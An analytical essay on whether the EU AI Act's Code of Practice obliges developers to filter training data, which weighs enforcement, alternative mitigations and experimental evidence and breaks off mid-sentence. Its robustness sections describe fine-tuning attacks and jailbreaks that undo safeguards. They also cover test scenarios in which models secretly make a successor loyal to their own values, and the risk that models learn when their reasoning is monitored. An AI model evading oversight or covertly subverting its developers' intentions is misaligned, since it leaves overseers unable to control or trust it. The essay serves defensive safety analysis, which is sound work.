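How far a developer is bound to filter its training data depends on what it commits to in writing. If it promises to remove documents on enhancing pathogens from the pre-training data of any model that it expects to reach its second biological tier, it has little freedom left on the point, and the AI Office can check whether it kept that promise. A developer that says its mitigations "may include data filtering where appropriate" has promised almost nothing beyond what Measure 5.1 already requires.

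Companies therefore have an incentive to be vague. The main restraint is that Commitment 1 expressly requires a Framework to be state-of-the-art, and the Code repeats this standard for updates. The AI Office could object that a Framework for highly capable models falls short of the standard if it has no credible plan for dangerous knowledge in the training data. This objection would face the same uncertainty about what the state of the art is, but it would at least rest on an operative provision rather than a recital.

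A company's first Framework may come too late to affect the training data of its first model with systemic risk. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has such a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It may have assembled the training data well before then. A promise to filter pre-training data would then mainly affect later models, unless the company was describing filtering it had already done.

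A signatory can withdraw a promise to filter, but it must record in a changelog how and why it changed the Framework. It must also give the AI Office access to the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. At least every 12 months from the model's release, the signatory must assess its own adherence to the Framework, noting any departures and the reasons for them. If those departures could continue, it must plan how to correct them.

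Some Frameworks also contain a marginal-risk clause, which covers situations in which a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. A company might use such a clause to abandon a plan to filter, arguing that the dangerous knowledge is already available from its rival's model. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office would probably be sceptical of a company that routinely invoked one to save the cost of filtering.

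A company that breaks a promise in its Framework breaches the Code, but does not automatically breach the Act. It could try to show that it mitigated the risk adequately by other means, but this would be awkward because it had said it would need filtering at that level of risk. To be convincing, it would have to explain what had changed, for example that a new safeguard worked better.

### Guidance, standards and revision

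The AI Office could settle much of this by stating when it expects developers to filter, since recital (i) ties the chapter's interpretation to the Office's guidance. Guidance could identify filtering as the state of the art for a particular risk, or explain what evidence would justify not filtering, though it could not turn "examples" into "requirements". Existing guidance does neither. The enforcement section of the Commission's 2025 guidelines contains no position on filtering as a safety mitigation, and CADE's account of the July 2026 taskforce meeting mentions monitoring, marginal-risk clauses and copyright, but not filtering.

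The Future Society wants the AI Office to publish guidance on how to assess the state of the art and to keep a register of measures that qualify as state of the art. Anyone could submit evidence for a measure, and the AI Office would assess it, with help from the Act's scientific panel where necessary. Listing filtering in the register would matter more to signatories than its place at the top of the list in Measure 5.1. A company that disagreed with the listing could presumably submit evidence for its alternative.

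Harmonised standards could further change whether providers have to filter. The European Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool that providers can use until such standards are developed and approved, which had not happened when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. If the standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission may adopt common specifications through an implementing act. If a standard required filtering, providers would have to filter to get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with it, but they could choose to prove compliance in another way.

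A revision of the Code could also make the wording firmer or weaker. Dastra expects a review at least every two years, the interval the chairs also suggested as an example. Counting from publication, the first would be due by July 2027. The drafters kept the list optional in December 2024 because, they said, the field had few solutions known to work. That reason will carry less weight if the evidence on filtering is much stronger by the time of the review.

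### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, which carries the amended text of July 2026, the Commission may request measures from a provider where "necessary and appropriate". It may ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (which concern matters such as documentation, copyright and authorised representatives), take mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

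The Commission's power to request compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission therefore can't use that power to tell a provider to filter training data for that purpose. It has to use its power to request mitigation measures, which is available only after an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at ...". An absence of filtering would not be enough, and the Commission would need evidence from the model itself, for example that it gives usable instructions for making a weapon.

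Once the Commission has that evidence, the wording of Article 93 does not prevent it from requesting filtering, because "mitigation measures" is a general term and the article does not list permitted ones. The difficulty is practical, because the developer would have to repeat the pre-training. The model would remain dangerous in the meantime unless the Commission also restricted access to it. If the parameters were already public, a filtered replacement would not change the copies people had downloaded.

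A request to retrain would therefore be hard to defend as "necessary and appropriate" when blocking dangerous answers or withdrawing the model would reduce the risk sooner. It would be easier to defend if quicker measures had failed and the provider wanted to keep the model on the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have infringed the Act.

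A request to filter fine-tuning data is more plausible, because fine-tuning costs far less to repeat than pre-training. If an evaluation showed that a model systematically disguised its reasoning, and the worked solutions used for fine-tuning were the cause, a request to remove them and repeat the fine-tuning might well be proportionate. The chapter's own example of filtering, removing unfaithful chain-of-thought traces, is also closer to this request than to a request to remove virology papers.

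The Commission's guidelines do say something about retraining, but in a different context. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" material, where any of the following applies:

- It is impossible to do so for actions performed in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data is unavailable.
- Retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

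A provider that relies on this passage must disclose and justify doing so in its copyright policy and its public summary of training content. Article 53 requires both documents, so the passage is weak support for a provider asked to address a systemic risk under Article 55. It does suggest that the Commission recognises how costly retraining can be.

Negotiation could produce a binding commitment that specifically requires filtering. Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigations during that dialogue, the Commission may make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company might offer to filter the training data of its next model in return for keeping the current one on the market with tighter safeguards. Article 93 doesn't specify whether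 commitments may cover models that do not yet exist, but its wording seems broad enough to allow this if the commitments address the systemic risk in question. The Commission can reopen proceedings against a company that breaks its binding commitments.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act or fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

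These grounds determine when a company could be fined for failing to filter. If the Commission requests filtering and the company refuses, it can be fined for the refusal itself. Without a request, the Commission would have to show that the company infringed Article 55 by leaving a systemic risk inadequately mitigated. It could use the absence of filtering as evidence, but the company could answer that its other mitigations were sufficient. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page also records.

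Signing the Code may reduce a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments a provider has made in a code of practice. Under the guidelines, however, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the provider has implemented them in line with the Code. A signatory that promised to filter and then did not would have little claim to a reduction for that promise.

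The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Providers choose their pre-training data long before release, so a provider might argue that the period began when it decided not to filter. This argument would probably fail. The period for continuing conduct begins only when the conduct ends, and a provider arguably infringes Article 55 for as long as it keeps an inadequately mitigated model on the market.

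## How does filtering relate to the other mitigations the Code lists?

Whether a developer needs to filter depends largely on what else it can do to make its model's risks acceptable. Measure 5.1 gives seven other examples of safety mitigations, most of which act on a model that already exists, while filtering affects what the model learns in the first place.

### The eight examples

The last column of the table shows, with invented cases, how each kind of mitigation might reduce a biological risk.

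| Example in Measure 5.1 | What it acts on | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Filtering and cleaning training data | What the model learns | The developer removes papers on enhancing pathogens before training |
| **2.** Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | What goes in and out | A classifier blocks questions and answers about culturing a pathogen |
| **3.** Changing the model's behaviour | How the model behaves | The developer fine-tunes the model to refuse such questions |
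| **4.** Staging access | Who gets access | Only vetted laboratories can use the model for the first six months |
| **5.** Offering tools to other actors | The surroundings | The developer gives away a classifier to companies that build on the model |
| **6.** High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees | How the model behaves | A calculation puts an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous answer |
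| **7.** Safe ecosystems of AI agents | The surroundings | An AI agent that orders DNA has to identify itself to the supplier |
| **8.** Other emerging mitigations, such as making chains of thought transparent | Depends on the technique | A monitor reads the model's reasoning for signs of a disguised weapons project |

The fifth example is already common among developers of open-weight models. Several release companion "guard" models, such as Qwen3Guard, that screen text for safety, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The sixth is probably the hardest to achieve for a large language model.

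The Code numbers its examples but does not rank them. They aren't in chronological order either, since the Code lists input and output filters before fine-tuning, which a developer would normally do first. A signatory can combine the mitigations, and in practice nearly every developer would.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures similar to those in the Code and ranked them. Input and output filtering was among the eight priorities, with 51% to 84% of experts agreeing that it would work, depending on the type of risk. Data curation, which included filtering out high-risk content, was not among the eight. This is fairly weak evidence against training-data filtering, because a measure had to do well across four very different areas, from weapons to discrimination, to become a priority. Only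 8% of the respondents worked in industry, and the survey predates the main experiments on filtering hazardous biology.

### How the Frontier Model Forum classes filtering

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025) appeared ten days before the chapter. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, and describes practices those members use or are researching. It sorts mitigations into five classes: capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for the wider ecosystem. The first four correspond closely to the Code's first four examples, though in a different order.

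The Forum classes data filtering as capability limitation, along with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. It therefore treats filtering mainly as a way to limit what a model can do, whereas the Code's only example of filtering concerns what a model tends to do.

The Forum has several reservations about filtering. Much hazardous knowledge is also useful, and removing all of it would "severely degrade model usefulness" in science, medicine and security. A model may also infer dangerous information from harmless material, for instance by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques. Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model on it.

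The Forum concludes that developers should combine filtering with other mitigations. It adds that developers currently rely more on mitigations applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. This makes sense for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but those mitigations are much less helpful to a company that publishes its model's parameters. The Forum acknowledges that companies that publish parameters may work differently.

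Combining mitigations can stop more dangerous requests than using one alone. Suppose refusal training stops nine in ten dangerous requests, and an output filter catches 19 in 20 of the dangerous answers that remain. If their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous request in 200 succeeds. Their failures are often related, however, because an attacker who disguises a weapons question as homework may get past both. Data filtering fails for different reasons, so an attacker who gets past the refusals and the output filter is still left with a model that has little knowledge of the subject.

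Filtering could also interfere with other mitigations. Developers sometimes use a second copy of a model to screen the first one's inputs and outputs. If filtering has removed much of the virology from the training data, that copy might be worse at recognising a dangerous question about viruses. The developer would then need a separate classifier trained on such material.

### Filtering, refusals, classifiers and staged access

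The most common alternatives to filtering pre-training data are refusal training, input and output filters, and staged access. The table compares them with data filtering.

| Mitigation | When the developer must decide | Changes after release | Effect of publishing the parameters | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filtering pre-training data** | Before pre-training | The developer can add knowledge, but can reliably remove it only by training again | Remains in every copy, though others can teach the model the missing material | The model is weaker on the subject for everyone |
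| **Refusal training** | After pre-training | Possible through further fine-tuning | Users can train the refusals away | The model refuses some harmless questions |
| **Input and output filters** | At any time before or after release | Easy | Users can run the model without them | Blocked questions, delays and some loss of privacy |
| **Staged access** | Before release | The developer can widen or narrow access | Ends, because anyone can download the model | Waiting, identity checks and exclusion |

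Filtering is the least flexible of the four. A developer that removes too much can train the model further on some of the documents it held back, but removing too little is harder to correct. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore "unlearned" capabilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering in open-weight models, likewise concludes that techniques applied after training typically fail to remove unwanted knowledge deeply. A developer that is unsure about a set of documents therefore has some reason to leave them out at first, especially if it plans to publish the parameters.

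Refusal training changes behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. According to the Forum, a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. An attacker can get past input and output filters by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts, but a developer that discovers the method can update the filters without changing the model.

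Filtering and classifiers also burden different people. A vaccine researcher whose question a classifier blocks can apply for an account with fewer restrictions, if the developer offers one. Such an account would not help if the developer never trained the model on the relevant virology, because the model would lack the knowledge to answer.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that avoids this problem. The developer trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small subset of its parameters. It can then keep the full model for trusted users and delete those parameters from the version for everybody else. The Code does not name the technique, but it could count as an "emerging" mitigation under the eighth example. As with filtering, the developer must decide to use it before training.

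### How a signatory decides what is enough

The Code lets the signatory choose between these mitigations, subject to the procedure in Measures 4.1 and 4.2. The signatory first defines its systemic risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria for risks where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four compulsory risks. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

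A model can reach a high tier and still be acceptable if its mitigations are good enough. Tiers depend on capabilities, and Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to draw out those capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. Their definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safety mitigations. A model that merely refuses to discuss pathogens therefore stays in the same tier, because it still has the knowledge. The refusals can only support an argument that the risk is acceptable at that tier. Unlike most of the alternatives, filtering can put the model in a lower tier, provided that evaluators cannot easily restore what it removed.

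The signatory then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for several kinds of error and change:

- The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to draw out everything the model can do.
- Users may circumvent or disable the mitigations.

The Code gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk.

Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It must then add mitigations and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

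This procedure tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and does not require the signatory to find the best mitigation. A signatory whose classifiers and refusals already make the risk acceptable does not have to add filtering, even if filtering would reduce the risk further. The main counterargument is that signatories often have to adopt the state of the art, but it is uncertain whether that duty applies to safety mitigations.

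### Why filtering has to come earlier

The procedure suits mitigations that a developer can add to a finished model, such as a classifier. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, and by then pre-training is over. A signatory therefore has to filter based on forecasts or leave filtering to its next model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run. Commitment 5 requires mitigations along the entire lifecycle, so a developer that filters its data before the run is, strictly speaking, acting before the lifecycle begins. The developer should still be able to rely on the filter as a mitigation, since it affects the model throughout its life. But the chapter does not require a signatory to carry out a full assessment before it finalises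 the training data.

The signatory knows early that the chapter will apply, because the guidelines tell providers to estimate their training compute before the run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. But the Framework can still come too late for a company's first model above the threshold. If a company makes its estimate on 1 March, starts training on 8 March and notifies the Commission on 15 March, it has until 12 April to confirm its Framework, five weeks into the run.

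The lighter checks during development are a partial remedy. A signatory chooses the trigger points for these checks and may define them by training compute. For example, it could test the model after a fifth of the run and filter the remaining data more strictly if the model performed better on biology than forecast. However, the model would keep much of what it had already learnt, and testing a half-trained model may not reliably predict what the finished one can do.

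Filtering training data early does not exempt a company from the Safety and Security chapter, because the Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason for removing a model from the systemic-risk category. A provider that contests its classification can describe how it curated its data, but only as evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A model trained without virology data could still be among the most advanced in everything else.

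### Two companies near the same tier

Suppose Company A and Company B have each finished a model without filtering its training data for biology. Both models score 57 out of 100 on a test of how much they help a novice with laboratory work on viruses, and both companies set the next biological tier at 60 in their Frameworks. Company A will sell access through an interface on its own servers, while Company B will publish its model's parameters. These figures are invented, and a real assessment would use several kinds of evidence.

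Both models score below the tier before the companies add a safety margin. Company A adds five points, for a total of 62, mainly in case its testers missed something. Company B adds ten, for a total of 67, because anyone will be able to retrain its model or connect it to better tools for years to come. Both companies therefore treat their models as having reached the tier.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should leave a wider margin for open-weight models by setting the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively. They reason that restricted access and built-in safeguards reduce the risk only while a model stays proprietary. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

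Company A has several ways to make the risk acceptable without filtering. It can train the model to refuse, run classifiers on inputs and outputs, ban suspicious accounts and reserve detailed virology for vetted laboratories. If someone finds a way round the classifiers, it can update them or suspend access. Company A may reasonably prefer these measures to filtering the data for its next model, because vaccine researchers would keep a useful tool. But the measures depend on keeping the parameters secret, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers or the vetting. Company A therefore still has some reason to filter as a second line of defence.

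Company B has fewer options, and the European Commission states that providers of models with systemic risk must meet all the obligations even if their models are open-source. Measure 5.1 requires Company B's mitigations to be appropriate "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". An appendix to the chapter lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk.

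A mitigation that is adequate for Company A may therefore be inadequate for Company B. Attackers can remove refusals from Company B's model, and Tse and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. Company B can publish a guard model and restrict dangerous uses in its licence, but an attacker will ignore both. Company B also cannot force anyone to install a later fix.

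The difference between the companies is smaller if the attackers are amateurs. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But once one of these actors removes the safeguards, they can share the modified model with many others.

Company B can still offer access through an interface before it publishes the parameters, which the Code gives as an example of staging. This gives the company time to test the model in use, but it cannot recall the parameters once it publishes them. Its remaining alternatives are to keep the parameters private or publish a less capable model.

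If Company B wants to publish a model of similar general ability, filtering is probably its best option among the eight examples, because the effect remains in every copy. Suppose it retrains the model on filtered data, and the new version scores 45 even after testers have tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Adding the ten-point margin gives 55, which is below the tier. If Company B had filtered the data before the first run, it would have saved the cost of the second.

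*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open-weight models, interprets the Code as encouraging developers of these models to focus on safeguards before release, because monitoring is difficult afterwards. This describes Company B's position well but goes slightly beyond the text. The chapter contains no separate instruction for open-weight developers, and it still requires them to monitor their models after release, which Company B could do by watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse.

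Company B would probably not rely on filtering alone either. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering and "circuit-breaking", training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful material, could together be a key part of managing the risks of open-weight models. Company B would have to choose the filter before pre-training but could add circuit-breaking afterward.

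## Does filtering meet the Code's test of robustness?

Filtering withstands attack better than most other safeguards when the aim is to keep dangerous scientific knowledge out of a model, but it fails if an attacker supplies the missing information. It is less effective against hacking skills, which overlap with ordinary programming. For shaping a model's tendencies, adding good examples to the training data has worked better than removing bad ones.

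Measure 5.1 gives two examples of the adversarial pressure that safety mitigations must withstand. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to undo its safeguards. In jailbreaking, someone words a request so that the model answers a question it would normally refuse. The Code doesn't specify how many training steps or jailbreak attempts a mitigation must survive. The purpose of Commitment 5 suggests that mitigations are robust enough if the risk stays acceptable when the expected attackers try to defeat them. A company that runs its model on its own servers mainly has to worry about jailbreaks. A company that publishes the model's parameters has to expect both kinds of attack for as long as copies exist.

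The Code's wording leaves open whether each mitigation must be robust by itself. Each one probably does not have to be, because a signatory judges the risk that remains after all its mitigations. A filter with a known weakness can still be part of an adequate set of mitigations if another one covers that weakness.

### How much knowledge filtering removes

Three sets of experiments compared models trained with and without filtering. *Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed documents about CBRN weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also tried removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Because their models were too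 small to show dangerous capabilities, they removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest model** | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" size | 1.8 billion parameters |
| **Material removed** | Documents on hazardous biology | Documents on CBRN weapons | Medical documents or tokens |
| **Targeted knowledge after filtering** | No better than guessing on the harder of two tests | 30.8% correct, down from 33.7% (guessing gives 25%) | Close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions |
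| **Other knowledge** | No observed loss | No significant loss | Slight loss in biology |
| **Fine-tuning attack** | Yes | No | Yes |

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the public test of hazardous biology used in *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

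Filtering had a much smaller effect at Anthropic, where it reduced the model's margin above guessing by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. One likely reason is that the unfiltered model scored so low to begin with, whereas the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored over 50% on the public test. Chen and colleagues also chose a filtering threshold that spared the model's other abilities, while *Deep Ignorance* deliberately erred towards removing too much data.

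Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. When an otherwise harmless article contains a dangerous sentence, a document filter must either leave the sentence in or discard the whole article.

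All these models are small by the standards of the AI Act. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train. The Act's threshold for systemic risk is roughly 440 times that figure and some 25,000 times the estimate for Rathi and Radford's largest model. Encouragingly, filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

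### Retraining and jailbreaks

A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo most safeguards applied after pre-training, but a filtered model first has to learn the subject that was filtered out. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. They also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit-breaking, a post-training safeguard. This matters for open-weight models because thousands of ordinary users may fine-tune them for harmless purposes.

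Still, 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run it for that long can probably run it for longer. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. They borrowed test questions and documents that had cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection that was actually dangerous might need scarcer expertise. They concede that nobody knows how much an attack's success depends on the effort put into such a collection.

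This creates a security problem for any developer that filters, because the documents its classifier removes are a ready-made collection for retraining the model. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models but withheld the documents it had filtered out. A signatory would be wise to protect its removed documents about as carefully as its parameters.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They fine-tuned each model until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one. Their document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much training text as a model that had undergone unlearning, while the model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much. Larger models also caught up with proportionally less fine-tuning. The robustness of filtering therefore depends heavily on how a developer does it, and a signatory can't simply cite the best published result for its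 own filter.

Jailbreaks are less of a problem, because a model cannot output information it never learnt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* generally resisted automatically generated jailbreak text better than models with circuit-breaking. They did worse than the circuit-breaking models when the attacker put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, though still better than a model with no protection. Models with both filtering and circuit-breaking withstood the sample questions.

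Filtering may also help or hinder refusal training. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models could recognise medical text fairly well, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer that wants its model to discuss one and refuse the other may therefore need a separate classifier.

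### Information supplied in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* tested how much supplied information helps an attacker, using 1,000 new questions about hazardous biology and giving the models a paper abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well on the questions. Circuit-breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no defence worked when the abstracts were combined with fine-tuning.

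Measure 5.1 doesn't mention this attack, but recital (b) says that signatories should take account of other software that the model may foreseeably be integrated into. Many products give models access to web search, so a signatory could hardly ignore the attack.

How serious the weakness is depends on what the attacker needs. The researchers note that someone who can find a document with a search tool may gain little from having a model read it. A non-expert could easily answer their test questions with the abstract at hand, so a good score mostly reflects reading comprehension. Combining 50 papers into a working laboratory procedure is much harder, and a model with no background in virology might fail at it. But the models in the experiment were poor at reading comprehension by current standards, and a more capable model may be able to learn a good deal from the papers.

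Rathi and Radford see some consolation in this, because a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject will reason about it at length, which gives a monitor more text in which to spot a weapons project. However, that only helps a company that runs the model itself, because an attacker with a copy of the parameters can switch the monitor off.

### Hacking skills

Hacking skills are harder to filter out than weapons knowledge. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, so a developer can remove attack manuals from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking.

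The best available example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced in October 2026 as an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class with reduced capabilities for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot has not signed the Code, but an open-weight signatory might face the same choice.

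Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| **Kimi K3**, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro**, as released | 81% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1-Flash**, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro**, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they prevented only 9.5 points, about a sixth, of the 57.2-percentage-point rise in score that would otherwise have occurred from one model to the next. The released model also scored close to Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, on a test of coding agents. Moonshot seems to have preserved the model's general coding ability, which may be why so much of its hacking ability remained.

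The filter may have covered only part of the training. Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as building on K3 with much more training, so anything K3 had already learnt about hacking probably remained. Filtering from the beginning might work better, though the overlap between hacking and programming would still limit it.

A signatory could not defend an 81% score merely by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model scored higher, an argument the AI Office wants companies to use only in exceptional circumstances. The signatory would need other mitigations, which are hard to maintain in an open-weight model. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in tests by the US and UK governments. If its successor's refusals are similarly weak, protection would depend mostly on the filter.

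### A model's tendencies

The Code's own example of filtering concerns propensities, where the evidence is quite different. *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier studies in which developers removed toxic text from the training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. The paper suggests that filtering may work for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any text.

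In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems they read about. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them more than 4,000 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend.

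The filter removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. The removed material made up 9.3% of the pre-training documents. Other models were trained on all of that material plus extra machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The extra documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

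| Training data | Questions related to the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered** | 45% | 40% |
| **Discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Examples of bad behaviour added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Examples of good behaviour added** | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of good AI behavior helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. A model trained on almost no text about AI gets no such examples. The benefit persisted after further training in helpfulness and safety. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

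A developer can also add examples late. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last 1% of the base model's training. A signatory that discovers a bad tendency in a nearly finished model could therefore try this, whereas filtering would mean repeating the pre-training. Adding documents fits better under the third example in Measure 5.1, changing the model's behaviour in the interests of safety, because it isn't filtering or cleaning.

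These results fall short of showing robustness. The models were tested on choices between two written options, which is a poor substitute for watching them work on a long task, and they did not undergo the reinforcement learning that leading companies use to teach reasoning. The effects persisted after harmless retraining, but the good examples did not prevent "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. An attacker could presumably exploit this weakness.

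None of these experiments removed unfaithful chain-of-thought traces, so the Code's own example of filtering remains largely untested. Filtering can also miss data that causes misalignment, because each document may look harmless by itself. It is more likely to work when a bad tendency depends on specific knowledge. For example, Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor chains of thought, since a model might use them to work out when someone is reading its reasoning.

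### The cost to legitimate users

A developer could make a filter more robust by removing most biology from the training data, but the model would then be little use to medical researchers. Recital (f) of the Code calls for precise biosecurity methods but does not prohibit blunt filters. However, removing harmless research is arguably not "necessary", and therefore not "appropriate", if a more precise filter would work equally well.

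The general tests in the experiments found little damage, but they could easily have missed the loss of knowledge that specialists, such as vaccine researchers, would need. *Deep Ignorance* tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped with the hazardous material. Its stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents.

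A second check can save some of this material. In the final phase of training, filtering with the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, but having a classifier review the flagged documents reduced this to 4.96%. The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so more precise filtering need not require much computing power. Token filtering goes further in the direction recital (f) encourages. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it consistently did less harm to the model's ability in biology than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical ability.

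Filtered models also don't always decline questions they can't answer correctly. Some of Rathi and Radford's models answered medical questions fluently but wrongly, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer that filters out a subject should therefore train the model to decline questions about it, to avoid misleading honest users as well as to stop dishonest ones.

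A developer could train a second version of the filtered model on the removed material for trusted users, which Rathi and Radford found would be reasonably efficient. *Deep Ignorance* suggests letting trusted users' models search a restricted database. This would rely on a filtered model's ability to use documents it is given, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. An open-weight developer could use either method if it published only the filtered model and kept the second version or the database private.

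### How a signatory must measure the effect

Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires a signatory to test how well its safety mitigations work, including under fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking, with at least state-of-the-art techniques, so it can't rely on published experiments alone. The depth of testing depends on how much the signatory relies on the mitigation. A company that needs its filter to keep an open-weight model below a biological tier has to test the filter rigorously, while one that filters only as a backup to its classifiers can do less.

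The appendix requires the signatory to take three things into account, which for filtering would mean roughly the following:

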